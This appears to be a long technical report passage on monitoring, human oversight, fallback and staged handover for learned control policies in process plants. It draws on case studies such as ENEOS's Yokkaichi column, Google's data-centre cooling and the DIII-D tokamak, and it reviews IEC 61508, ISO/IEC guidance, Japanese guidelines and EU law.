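Another remedy is a test designed for continuous checking, which keeps a running score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average while the plant behaves as assumed. Under that assumption, the chance that the score ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the test runs. For the noisy tank policy, the monitor can multiply the score at each step by the likelihood of the command with a shift of 0.1, divided by its likelihood without one. If the shift is real, the score reaches 1,000 in about 55 minutes on average. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies this idea to barrier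 functions, with a threshold that changes over time. The method limits the probability of a false alarm in each episode of operation, whenever the episode ends. If an episode is a week and the limit is 1%, a false alarm should occur at most about once in two years.

Munn and colleagues' hardware test shows how far a learned monitor can be from that standard. They ran their humanoid 63 times with faults or disturbances and 15 times without. With an added range check, the monitor detected 56 of the 63 problems and raised one false alarm. The best competing method detected 18 and raised two false alarms. But the 15 normal runs lasted at most 10 minutes each, so one false alarm corresponds to at least nine a day in continuous operation. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single event. The monitor also revealed badly tuned wrist controllers during installation, so it can be useful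 even where its alarm rate is too high for a control room.

### Alarms that a person can act on

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineering body, sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator console. The target is based on an operator needing ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the plant respond. A flood begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Floods should take up less than 1% of the time, and only about 5% of alarms should have the highest priority. The 19 daily false alarms from one tank would use about an eighth of the 144 alarms a day that the target allows.

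HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that before the 1994 accident, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The displays gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that alarms had bombarded them for five hours before the accident. It also says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out.

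A monitor for a learned policy can easily add to a flood, because one stuck valve may trigger the response, familiarity, level and filter alarms together. It is better to group them into a single message in plant units, with a reason and an action:

"The level is 3.9 points above set-point, outside the 2.7 to 3.7 expected after the last command. The inlet valve may be stuck. Check the valve position, and close the shut-off valve if the level keeps rising."

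An operator can check each part of this message against the plant. A message such as "anomaly score 0.93" gives them nothing to check.

The operator may still have too little time. If the valve is stuck in its normal position and the disturbance is 0.5 from then on, the level rises from 3.9 to 4.21, 4.50, 4.77 and 5.03 in successive minutes. That leaves the operator less than four minutes. To have ten minutes, the operator would need the alarm by the time the level reached about 1.6. If the monitor can't detect the fault that early, the shut-off valve has to close automatically.

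### Experiments with operators

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 people who controlled a simulated formaldehyde plant with or without advice from a system that included a learned controller. Those with advice reacted and recovered faster, followed the operating procedures more accurately and reported a lower workload. Outcomes for the plant were similar in both groups, but those with advice had lower situation awareness (their grasp of what the plant was doing) and lower overall performance. Eye tracking suggests a possible cause, since they looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures. In the scenario with an alarm flood, they had trouble recovering the plant and following the advice precisely. The abstract reports increased situation awareness, but the comparison between the groups does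 not support this.

Explanations are popular, but it is less clear that they improve operators' decisions. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), participants supervised a ship's collision-avoidance system that explained its proposed manoeuvre by comparing it with alternatives. They found the explanations helpful but reported more workload. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) gave people a summary of a driving policy to help them decide when to take over. Early results suggest the summaries may help, although participants differed widely in how they understood the policy.

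The best evidence comes from three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what individual controllers, interlocks and automatic programs were doing. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures, and showing its activity did not improve performance. A learned policy that controls one valve resembles the automation in the first two experiments, while one that chooses set-points across a plant is closer to that in the third. Operators may therefore get less help from such displays when the policy is hardest to follow.

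*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a follow-up report, reviewed tests of a prominent design model for military decision aids and found inconsistent effects on performance, workload and trust. It still treats hidden automation as dangerous, citing the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers deliberately hid an automatic flight-control function from pilots.

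Operators can also trust good automation too little. In a simulated chemical plant task, *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* found that people who experienced failures trusted the support less. On average, participants estimated that highly reliable support was about 75% reliable, well below the true figure. A monitor with frequent false alarms could lose operators' trust in the same way.

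### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people with a job they can no longer do well. She was writing about process plants, and most of her argument applies directly to learned policies.

Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, but one who has only watched for months may overcorrect and make it oscillate. Knowledge also fades when people don't use it. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for the plant's current state, which manual operators used to build up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong and the task is harder than normal.

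Operators struggle to check a running policy by watching it, because even motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Requiring them to write a log doesn't help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it was installed because it decides faster and better than they do. A second computer can solve part of this problem by repeating the calculations, but a person still has to judge whether a correctly calculated command is sensible.

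Bainbridge also warned that good control can hide a fault. Suppose the tank develops a slow leak and the policy has an integral term. The policy opens the inlet to compensate, so the level stays at its set-point and its display looks normal. Once the leak exceeds 1 point a minute, the fully open inlet cannot keep the level above −5. An operator who also sees the command drifting towards +0.75 gets a much earlier warning.

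In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested that operators keep up their skills by controlling the plant manually for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator where that is impractical. She also suggested that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. The second suggestion supports the case for a readable policy.

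A common model predicts that more automation improves routine performance but makes failures harder to handle. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with expert operators in a full nuclear simulator and found no such trade-off. In a reply to a critic, they add that human-factors models predicted little about performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies. These results are evidence against a simple rule that more automation makes operators worse at taking over. They are weaker evidence about whether skills fade over years, because the operators were experts whose jobs require regular training.

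*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues instead that human variability is an asset indispensable to common safety measures. An operator who improvises may save a plant in a situation that no designer foresaw. But improvising requires knowledge of the plant, so this argument strengthens the case for operator practice.

### Taking control away from the policy

An operator should be able to stop the policy at any time without first proving a fault. The monitor and the interlocks should be able to stop it too. Returning control to the policy should require a person to find the cause of the stop and approve the restart. Otherwise, the plant may switch back and forth between controllers, as in the earlier Simplex example. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends thresholds for returning to conventional control, and logs that distinguish the AI system's actions from those of people and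 other machines.

The right state to go to depends on the fault:

- **The policy's computer fails.** A backup PID controller on another computer can take over.
- **The valve sticks.** The backup would use the same valve, so a separate shut-off valve has to close.
- **The level sensor freezes.** The backup would receive the same false reading. It can switch to a second sensor, or hold the inlet in its normal position. From the set-point, a steady disturbance of 0.5 would then take about 14 minutes to push the level past +5, which gives an operator time to act.

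Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that halting a machine midway through an action may create a new hazard, and recommends that engineers approve exit states in advance. Engineers should then test these states by withdrawing permission at random moments and recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator.

In a planned handover, the valve should not jump. Suppose the backup's command is

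u(k) = −0.15 h(k) + c(k)

where c is the stored value of its integral part. At a level of 1, the policy's last command was +0.3. If c is zero, the backup commands −0.15 and the valve moves abruptly by 0.45. Setting c to 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45 makes the first backup command +0.3, and the integral part then adjusts it gradually. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. A manual control station can do the same by starting from the current valve position.

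If the last command was faulty, a smooth transfer is the wrong choice, and a jolt to the valve is worth accepting. Suppose the policy wrongly commands +0.7 at a level of 4. A backup that starts from this command and lowers c by 0.02 times the level each minute lets the level pass +5 within four minutes, even without disturbances. A backup that starts with c at zero immediately commands −0.6, and the level falls to 3.2.

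Some faults develop too quickly for a person to respond. If a corrupted command opens the inlet to +0.75 at a level of 4, with a disturbance of 0.5, the level reaches 5.05 one minute later. The humanoid in Munn and colleagues' tests has a control cycle of only 20 milliseconds, so its monitor triggers a prepared response, such as a safe stop or a controlled fall. Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For a deterministic policy, part of that response is simple because the second computer can recompute each command before it reaches the valve, block any that does not match, and hand control to the backup in the same cycle.

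## Handing over control in stages on real plants

Monitors and backup controllers let people take control away from a policy. Engineers can also give a policy control gradually, so that each step provides evidence for the next. The table sets out a four-step handover.

| Stage | Who sets the valves | What engineers learn | What sends the project back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator training | Nobody, since the plant is simulated | Whether the policy can control the modelled plant, even in situations too dangerous to cause on purpose | Broken limits, or no gain over present operation |
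| Engineering review | Operators, as before | What the policy would have commanded, given recorded and live data | Commands that engineers can't explain, or an unclear benefit |
| Suggestions entered by hand | Operators, who accept or refuse each suggestion | How the real plant responds to the accepted suggestions | Frequent refusals, or poor results from accepted suggestions |
| Closed-loop control within limits | The policy | How the policy performs when nobody screens its commands | Stops by operators, monitors or interlocks |

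Recorded data can't show how the plant would have reacted to a different command. Suppose the tank's log contains a level of 4, an operator's command of −0.6 and a next level of 3.2. If the policy would have commanded −0.2 instead, engineers need a model to calculate that the level would have fallen only to 3.6.

Having an operator enter the policy's suggestions by hand tests the plant's real response but adds a delay. The policy u = −0.95 h returns the tank to its set-point in one minute if its command takes effect at once. If the operator enters each command a minute late, the level swings around the set-point, and the swings take about 27 minutes to halve. A trial by hand could therefore lead engineers to reject a policy that works well in closed loop. The delay matters less on a slow plant.

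The operators also reject commands they dislike. If a suggestion arrives every 15 minutes and they refuse one in fifty, they block about two commands a day that would reach the plant under closed-loop control. Engineers should investigate those refusals before removing the operators' veto.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column in Japan owned by ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so good separation depends on a steady liquid level and careful heating. The column uses waste heat as well as steam, and rain or a sudden change in air temperature can disrupt the process. Attempts to automate two of its valves with PID and more advanced process control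 had failed, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes.

In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura says the company looked for a process that needed frequent operator actions and had a clear objective and useful data. It did not want to replace automatic loops that already worked well.

The project began in August 2020 with Yokogawa, the maker of the plant's control system. The team built a simulator of the column, where Yokogawa's reinforcement learning algorithm, FKDPP, learned a policy. Engineers then reviewed the policy against past and live data. According to the press release on the first field test (Yokogawa, 2022), they used past data to check, among other things, what the policy would have done when problems occurred. Their checks on live data included whether the product met its specification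 and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the team went back to training.

For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's suggestions and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. At one suggestion every 15 minutes, they would have made about 17,500 decisions, although consecutive decisions are too similar to count as independent tests. Sakura says the long review helped operators understand and trust the model.

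The policy then controlled both valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Rule-based limits restricted its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and the companies had planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, even though the review had already taken six months. Operators were free to stop it, but these ones asked first, and the AI must have stayed on after every call because nobody took over during the run. Some operators may therefore have wanted to take over even though none did. A plant that relies on its operators to stop a policy has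 to tell them beforehand that they don't need permission.

A revised model started work in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Over the following year it operated through seasonal temperature differences of about 40 °C, and ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023. According to Sakura, it has been in use for more than four years without model-related problems. The plant's staff say the policy works within 5% of the target level. They want to narrow this to about 2% with a new model, and will return to the current one if the new one fails.

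### How far the Yokkaichi figures go

These figures come from the companies themselves, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. A Yokogawa vice president told Hydrocarbon Processing, in *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), that the team used Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability to help check the model. The guidelines gave the review an external standard but did not provide an independent reviewer. The two managers who arranged the project, one from each company, had met on a committee that wrote guidelines of this kind for the industry ministry.

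The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's adoption announcement (2023), the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be much less than the column's total. For example, if maintaining the level took a quarter of the column's steam, a 40% cut would save 10% of the total. The comparison is also with earlier manual control, so other changes at the plant could account for part of the saving.

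Under the rule for failure-free trials, an engineer who sees no takeover in 840 hours can be 95% confident that takeovers would occur less than once in 280 hours, or about 12 days. Four years of continuous running without a model-related problem would lower the bound to about once in 16 months. The true bound is somewhat weaker, because the column shuts down for maintenance and the model changed at least once. Even 16 months is far short of eleven years, the best claim HSE accepts for an ordinary control system, so the column's protection against a serious accident still has to come from its interlocks.

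The fallback has a weakness too, because it depends on the operators' manual skills. Plant staff say they can simply stop the AI and return to normal operation of the control system, but for these two valves that meant manual control. Bainbridge's warning about fading skills applies to operators who have not needed to adjust the valves for years. The staff also say that a person can't operate both valves at once, as the policy does, so efficiency will probably drop somewhat after a handover even if the operators stay in practice.

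### From a project to a standard function

In November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces support for "AI control" and an "AI estimation" function. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a news summary written by AI without human review, describes an AI control block that runs in the same field controller as the ordinary loops and that operators follow on their usual screens, like a PID loop. It also describes the estimation function as calculating quantities such as a concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows.

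Le Fil IA also reports early results from Fadhili in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated policies control a gas-treatment unit for the oil company Aramco. In the first measurements, the unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation is still to come.

A built-in function removes much of the work of connecting a policy to a plant. It doesn't shorten the review, because results from a policy trained for one column don't show how a policy will perform on the next. At Yokkaichi, the first project took engineers from both companies 18 months. According to Le Fil IA, the plant's owner evaluates the model before it goes into service, so a buyer without similar engineering help must organise the middle two stages alone.

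### Cooling data centres and buildings

Google also moved from suggestions to direct control. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres, which operators checked and entered. The operators found that this took too much effort and asked whether they could get the same energy savings without it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the automatic version. Every five minutes, neural networks predict the effects of many possible actions, and the system chooses the one predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints.

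Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for Google's AI control of data centres. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence. It checks the rest against the operators' limits, and the data centre's local controller checks them again before carrying them out. The system is monitored continuously and switches automatically to a neutral state if it violates a constraint. Operators can also leave AI control at any time. On-site rules then take over, and the transfer is designed to avoid sudden changes. Google kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. It reported that the improvement in energy efficiency still grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later.

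It is less clear how much of this runs today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes cooling by reinforcement learning across Google's global fleet, but the 40% saving it cites dates from the first system in 2016. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller may be a form of predictive control. However, DeepMind and Google staff have described a reinforcement learning algorithm for commercial buildings as similar to the one in the data centres. Both systems learn to predict the results of actions and then search for the best action, so whether they count as reinforcement learning depends partly on how the term is defined.

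In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues worked with the equipment maker Trane to test a policy on the cooling plants of a university campus and a large mixed-use building. They had no accurate simulator, so they started from less than a year of plant records. The plants' rule-based controller had repeated many of the same actions throughout that period, so a network trained on the records learned to ignore actions. It predicted well on the records but was useless for choosing actions.

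The team responded with tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, running too many chillers at low load wastes energy, so the network's predicted energy use should rise with the number of chillers running. The team combined a few dozen such relationships into one score, which became the main test for releasing a new model. These tests served as an engineering review without a simulator, and they caught a fault that did not show up in the ordinary prediction error.

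Luo and colleagues also let the policy keep exploring while it ran real buildings. In 5% of its five-minute steps, or about 14 times a day, the policy chose at random from promising actions. Its choices in the other steps were not fully repeatable either, because each search began with a random sample of possible settings. Every candidate had to satisfy 59 action constraints and be predicted to stay within 24 sensor limits. The building managers accepted small violations of the sensor limits, which makes random exploration far easier to justify here than on a plant with hard constraints.

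The policy and the rule-based controller alternated days for three months at each site. After adjusting for weather and load, the team measured energy savings of 9% and 13%. This comparison is fairer than the one at Yokkaichi. However, the trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and savings were smaller on hot days and at high load.

Handing over control requires continued checks because a policy's improvements can depend on sensor errors that are later corrected. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor, so the policy learned to request 47 °F to get water at the permitted 45 °F. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same command would produce water at 47 °F, above the limit. The team retrained the model every day, but one day of new data might not be enough for it to unlearn this adjustment. Maintenance staff should therefore have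 the policy reviewed when they recalibrate a sensor.

### Control faster than any operator

Some plants are too fast for operators to enter suggestions by hand. In a tokamak, which confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion, disturbances in the plasma can grow within milliseconds. Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory built PACMAN, a framework for running learned models on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The laboratory announced it in September 2026 alongside a paper in the journal *Nuclear Fusion* (Nuclear News, *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models*, 2026). In *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026), Andy Rothstein, one of the lead developers, says that a focused operator responds in seconds, while PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds.

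*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments. In one, a reinforcement learning policy trained in a simulator set the power of the particle beams and microwaves that heat the plasma. The other four combined learned models with simpler rules or with model predictive control. For example, one network estimated the probability of a tearing mode, an instability that degrades the plasma. A rule redirected one microwave source to suppress the instability when the estimate passed 10%, and a second when it reached 20%. The network gave about 200 milliseconds of warning, and a person could read the rule.

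The team found partial substitutes for the missing stage. The network that predicted bursts at the plasma's edge passed its predictions to a separate controller instead of driving an actuator itself. Engineers could also replace those predictions with a test signal to check that the rest of the system responded correctly. And a tokamak runs in short shots, so people can correct a faulty input between shots.

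During a shot, protection has to be automatic. PACMAN checks its inputs for errors, such as measurements that are too old, and limits every command to a fixed range. A controller whose input fails sends no commands. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same actuator, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. Rothstein and colleagues warn that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest making a prepared shutdown sequence the default in future.

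The first model took months to install and the second a couple of days. Rothstein values the ability to install a model one week and a retrained version the next. That pace suits a research machine, but it would leave no time for a review like the one at Yokkaichi.

### Who could intervene

| Plant | Time between decisions | Who or what can stop the policy | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | About 15 minutes under manual control | Operators | Manual control of the two valves |
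| Google data centres (2018) | 5 minutes | Operators, automatic monitoring | Neutral state, on-site rules |
| Commercial buildings | 5 minutes | Trane, the developers, automatic checks | Rule-based controller |
| DIII-D tokamak | About 20 milliseconds, or 50 for the reinforcement learning policy | Automatic checks in each cycle | No command |

The commercial buildings had the best-tested fallback, because the rule-based controller ran each plant every other day. The fallback at Yokkaichi depends on skills that operators no longer use daily. On the tokamak, it is uncertain what the plasma will do next if the controller sends no command.

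An operator may not be able to keep up even with a cooling policy that acts every five minutes, because the policy can send two more commands in the ten minutes that the alarm guidance allows for a response. This is why both cooling systems could also stop automatically. In the commercial buildings, restarting was deliberately harder than stopping, because only Trane could switch the policy back on after someone had switched it off by hand.

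### Interruptions and abandoned projects

Luo and colleagues give the most open account of a policy having to give up control of a plant. In their trials, the rule-based controller took over whenever the policy broke a constraint by more than the permitted amount or failed to produce an action. Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other, so no candidate action was allowed. At other times bad data caused the takeover, and the team had to trace the problem with Trane and the building managers. The experiment also paused for part of August.

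The team resolved some of these conflicts by relaxing constraints. They had also noticed that the rule-based controller sometimes took actions forbidden to the policy. Building managers had never needed to write down their limits so precisely, so some mistakes were likely. But evidence gathered under the old limits doesn't cover the newly permitted actions. Each time engineers widen a policy's range, as Google also planned to do, they should first put the new range through the earlier stages.

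None of these interruptions ended a project, but it is hard to know how many other projects ended early. A company has little reason to publicise a policy that never left the simulator or that its operators refused to follow, so the reported successes can't show what share of attempts reach closed-loop control. Even the Yokkaichi accounts, which describe the return to training as part of the procedure, do not state how often it happened or what share of suggestions operators refused. A plant owner considering the same product could ask the vendor for both figures.

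## What safety standards and laws require

A plant owner must also show that a learned policy meets the safety standards and laws that apply to the plant. Most were written for conventional software, and several are changing. The requirements differ greatly depending on whether the policy only controls the plant or must also prevent accidents.

### Safety functions and integrity levels

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to danger. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to safety instrumented systems in process plants.

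Both start with a hazard analysis. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team goes through the plant section by section and applies guide words such as "more" or "no" to each quantity. For the tank, "more level" means an overflow, which could result from a stuck valve, a sensor that reads too low or a faulty policy. The team then defines a safety function, such as closing a separate shut-off valve when a second sensor reads +5, and works out how reliable it has to be, expressed as a safety integrity level (SIL).

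| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the owner accepts one overflow in 10,000 years. In the earlier example with an ordinary control system and an operator, the shut-off valve has to act about once in 114 years, so it may fail in at most 114/10,000, or 1.1%, of cases, which is within SIL 1. If a learned policy drives the tank to its limit once a month, the valve has to act 1.2 times a year with the same operator, so the per-hour column applies. One overflow in 10,000 years is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which requires SIL 3, two levels higher, even though the policy has no safety role in this example.

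Besides limiting failure rates, IEC 61508 sets rules for how engineers specify, design, review and test safety software, and these rules become stricter at each higher level. They are needed because hardware wears out at random, while a software fault is systematic, meaning the same conditions trigger it every time.

The calculation for the tank also assumes that the layers fail independently. If the policy controls the inlet and must also close it in an emergency, one corrupted parameter can both cause the high level and prevent the response. Only the operator can then prevent an overflow, and the expected rate is once in 114 years instead of once in 10,000. For this reason, IEC 61511 requires a control system that does not meet the standard to be separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. If a plant relies on ordinary control for a protective action anyway, it may claim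 at most a tenfold risk reduction for that action.

IEC 61511 requires plants to record how often each safety function has to act and to compare that rate with the one assumed in the design. If a policy triggered the shut-off valve every month, these records would show it.

### AI in the current and coming editions of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and has almost nothing on AI. Its software part includes a table of design techniques with one relevant entry, the use of AI to correct faults. The table makes no recommendation for or against this at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4, where a designer can still use it after justifying it to the assessor. The entry concerns programs that repair faults while a system runs, so it fits a learned control policy poorly.

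A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) lists a clarification of how the standard applies to AI among the main changes. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, the 2010 edition remains the published standard.

The new edition avoids the term "artificial intelligence" where possible and sorts software into technology classes instead. According to *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a page on the draft from the British standards body BSI, the first part applies as it stands to class I software. It also applies to class II software, together with extra requirements from a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope includes no such provision for class III software, although integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

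### How well engineers can assure a policy, and what it is for

The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that contains guidance but no binding requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The second describes the arrangement at Yokkaichi, where the existing interlocks stayed in place around the policy.

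The report classifies AI in two ways. The technology class depends on how well engineers can assure it:

- **Class I:** existing safety standards are enough to develop and review it.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but known additional methods can close the gap.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is enough.

The usage level depends on what the AI does. Level A covers AI in a safety-related system, with A1 for AI that can make the system's decisions automatically and A2 for AI that cannot. Level B covers AI used only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often that function has to act. At level D, separation and limits on the AI's behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function even indirectly.

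A policy that only controls the tank is therefore at level C or D. The policy that triggers the shut-off valve every month is at C. A policy that can only shift the set-point by up to 2 points comes close to D, because even the worst sequence of shifts keeps the tank within its limits, provided disturbances never exceed 0.7. A policy that decides when to close the shut-off valve is at A1.

The table applies both classifications to three policies. The assignment to classes is a judgement, which an assessor would have to confirm.

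| Policy | Likely class | If it only controls (C or D) | If it performs the safety function (A1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.15 h, with a learned gain | I | Ordinary engineering practice | Existing standards at the required SIL |
| Small network with a proof that the level stays in a band | II | Conventional protection, plus a check on how often it acts | Existing standards plus additional methods |
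| Large network that reads camera images | III | Possible if conventional protection copes with its worst commands | No accepted route |

A safety filter needs the same scrutiny. If the owner relies on it to prevent an overflow, it performs a safety function, whatever the policy behind it does. A barrier filter with a simple formula could be class I. A learned filter such as FAITH would be at A1 without a formal guarantee, so the owner would also need conventional protection.

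The successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into a specification. BSI describes a similar scope, with details on machine learning and general considerations on security threats. The third part, which gives application examples, was still a committee draft when its ISO/IEC comment period closed in April 2026. Designers may therefore have the new edition of IEC 61508 before the examples of how to apply it to class II software are finished.

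### Japan's guidelines for plants

Japan had a method written specifically for plants before any of this work appeared. In March 2021, the economy ministry and two other government bodies, acting as the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, issued the second edition of the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*. The two managers behind the Yokkaichi project, one from Yokogawa and one from the plant's owner, had helped write the guidelines.

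The council had asked companies why they used so little AI. One plant owner replied that it could trust AI only with non-critical equipment, which might not need maintenance in the first place. The guidelines address this by breaking "reliable" into three layers of quality:

1. Engineers state what the whole system, including its conventional parts, has to achieve in use.
2. They set targets for the learned part. One target is for risk avoidance, with levels 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and the other is for performance, with levels 0, 1 and 2.
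3. These targets determine how strict the requirements are for eight internal qualities, which concern the training data, the model, and its implementation and operation.

One worked example is a program that detects early signs of abnormal operation. Missed abnormalities count under risk avoidance and false alarms under performance. With levels of 0.1 and 1, the developers need an unbiased sample of normal operation but don't need a complete set of data on abnormalities. Such data would be weak evidence for a control policy, since the tank policy matters most near the limits, and records of normal operation contain little data there. Optimising plant operation is a separate use case in the guidelines, with its own examples.

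The guidelines include a template for recording each decision and the evidence for it. The second edition also clarifies how the AI assessment relates to HAZOP and similar studies, according to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*. This connection matters because a hazard study determines which of the policy's mistakes are dangerous, which an assessment of the model alone cannot do.

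### European law

The most relevant laws are the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers products such as robots and compressors, and its AI Act, which covers AI systems more generally. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Neither law has a separate category for learned controllers in process plants, so how they apply depends on the equipment and the controller's role.

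The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One group is listed uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Another is safety components in products that already need an outside assessment under certain EU laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products.

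The Omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says the effect will depend on what those requirements contain. Pressure equipment stays under the full regime, so a learned safety function on a reactor vessel will come under the AI Act, while one on a robot will come under the Machinery Regulation. Both sets of requirements are due by the same date.

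The legal requirements for most control policies depend on whether they count as safety components. Under the revised definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation does not qualify. A policy that saves steam therefore seems exempt, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

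The definition leaves open whether to judge that failure with or without the interlocks. If the tank holds a toxic liquid and the policy jams the inlet open, people are in danger unless the shut-off valve works. An owner who wants to rely on the exemption should therefore document the independent protection. This choice also affects who does the assessment. According to a European Parliament summary, the Machinery Regulation requires a third-party assessment for safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour.

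If a high-risk system was lawfully on the market before the new dates, the AI Act's duties apply to it only after its design changes significantly. The Act does not specify whether retraining a control policy is such a change, which could matter for a plant that updates its model regularly.

### Oversight, logging and fallback

Nine government agencies, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published the guidance on 3 December 2025. It is advice to owners of critical infrastructure and has no legal force. The table compares its wording with that of the two EU laws. The AI Act row applies only to high-risk systems.

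| Text | Human oversight | Logging | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | "possible at all times to correct the machinery" | "recording of data on the safety related decision-making process" | Protective devices "remain fully effective or give a stop command" |
| AI Act | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system" | "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to achieve robustness |
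| Operational-technology guidance | "Limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop" | Logs in which "AI decisions can be tracked for compliance and forensic analysis" | "failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual" |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to keep decision records for one year, but only for software that performs a safety function. It also requires a separate record of interventions and safety software versions covering five years. Neither rule covers the commands of a policy that controls the plant but performs no safety function, so an owner who wants to replay an incident involving such a policy must log more than the regulation requires.

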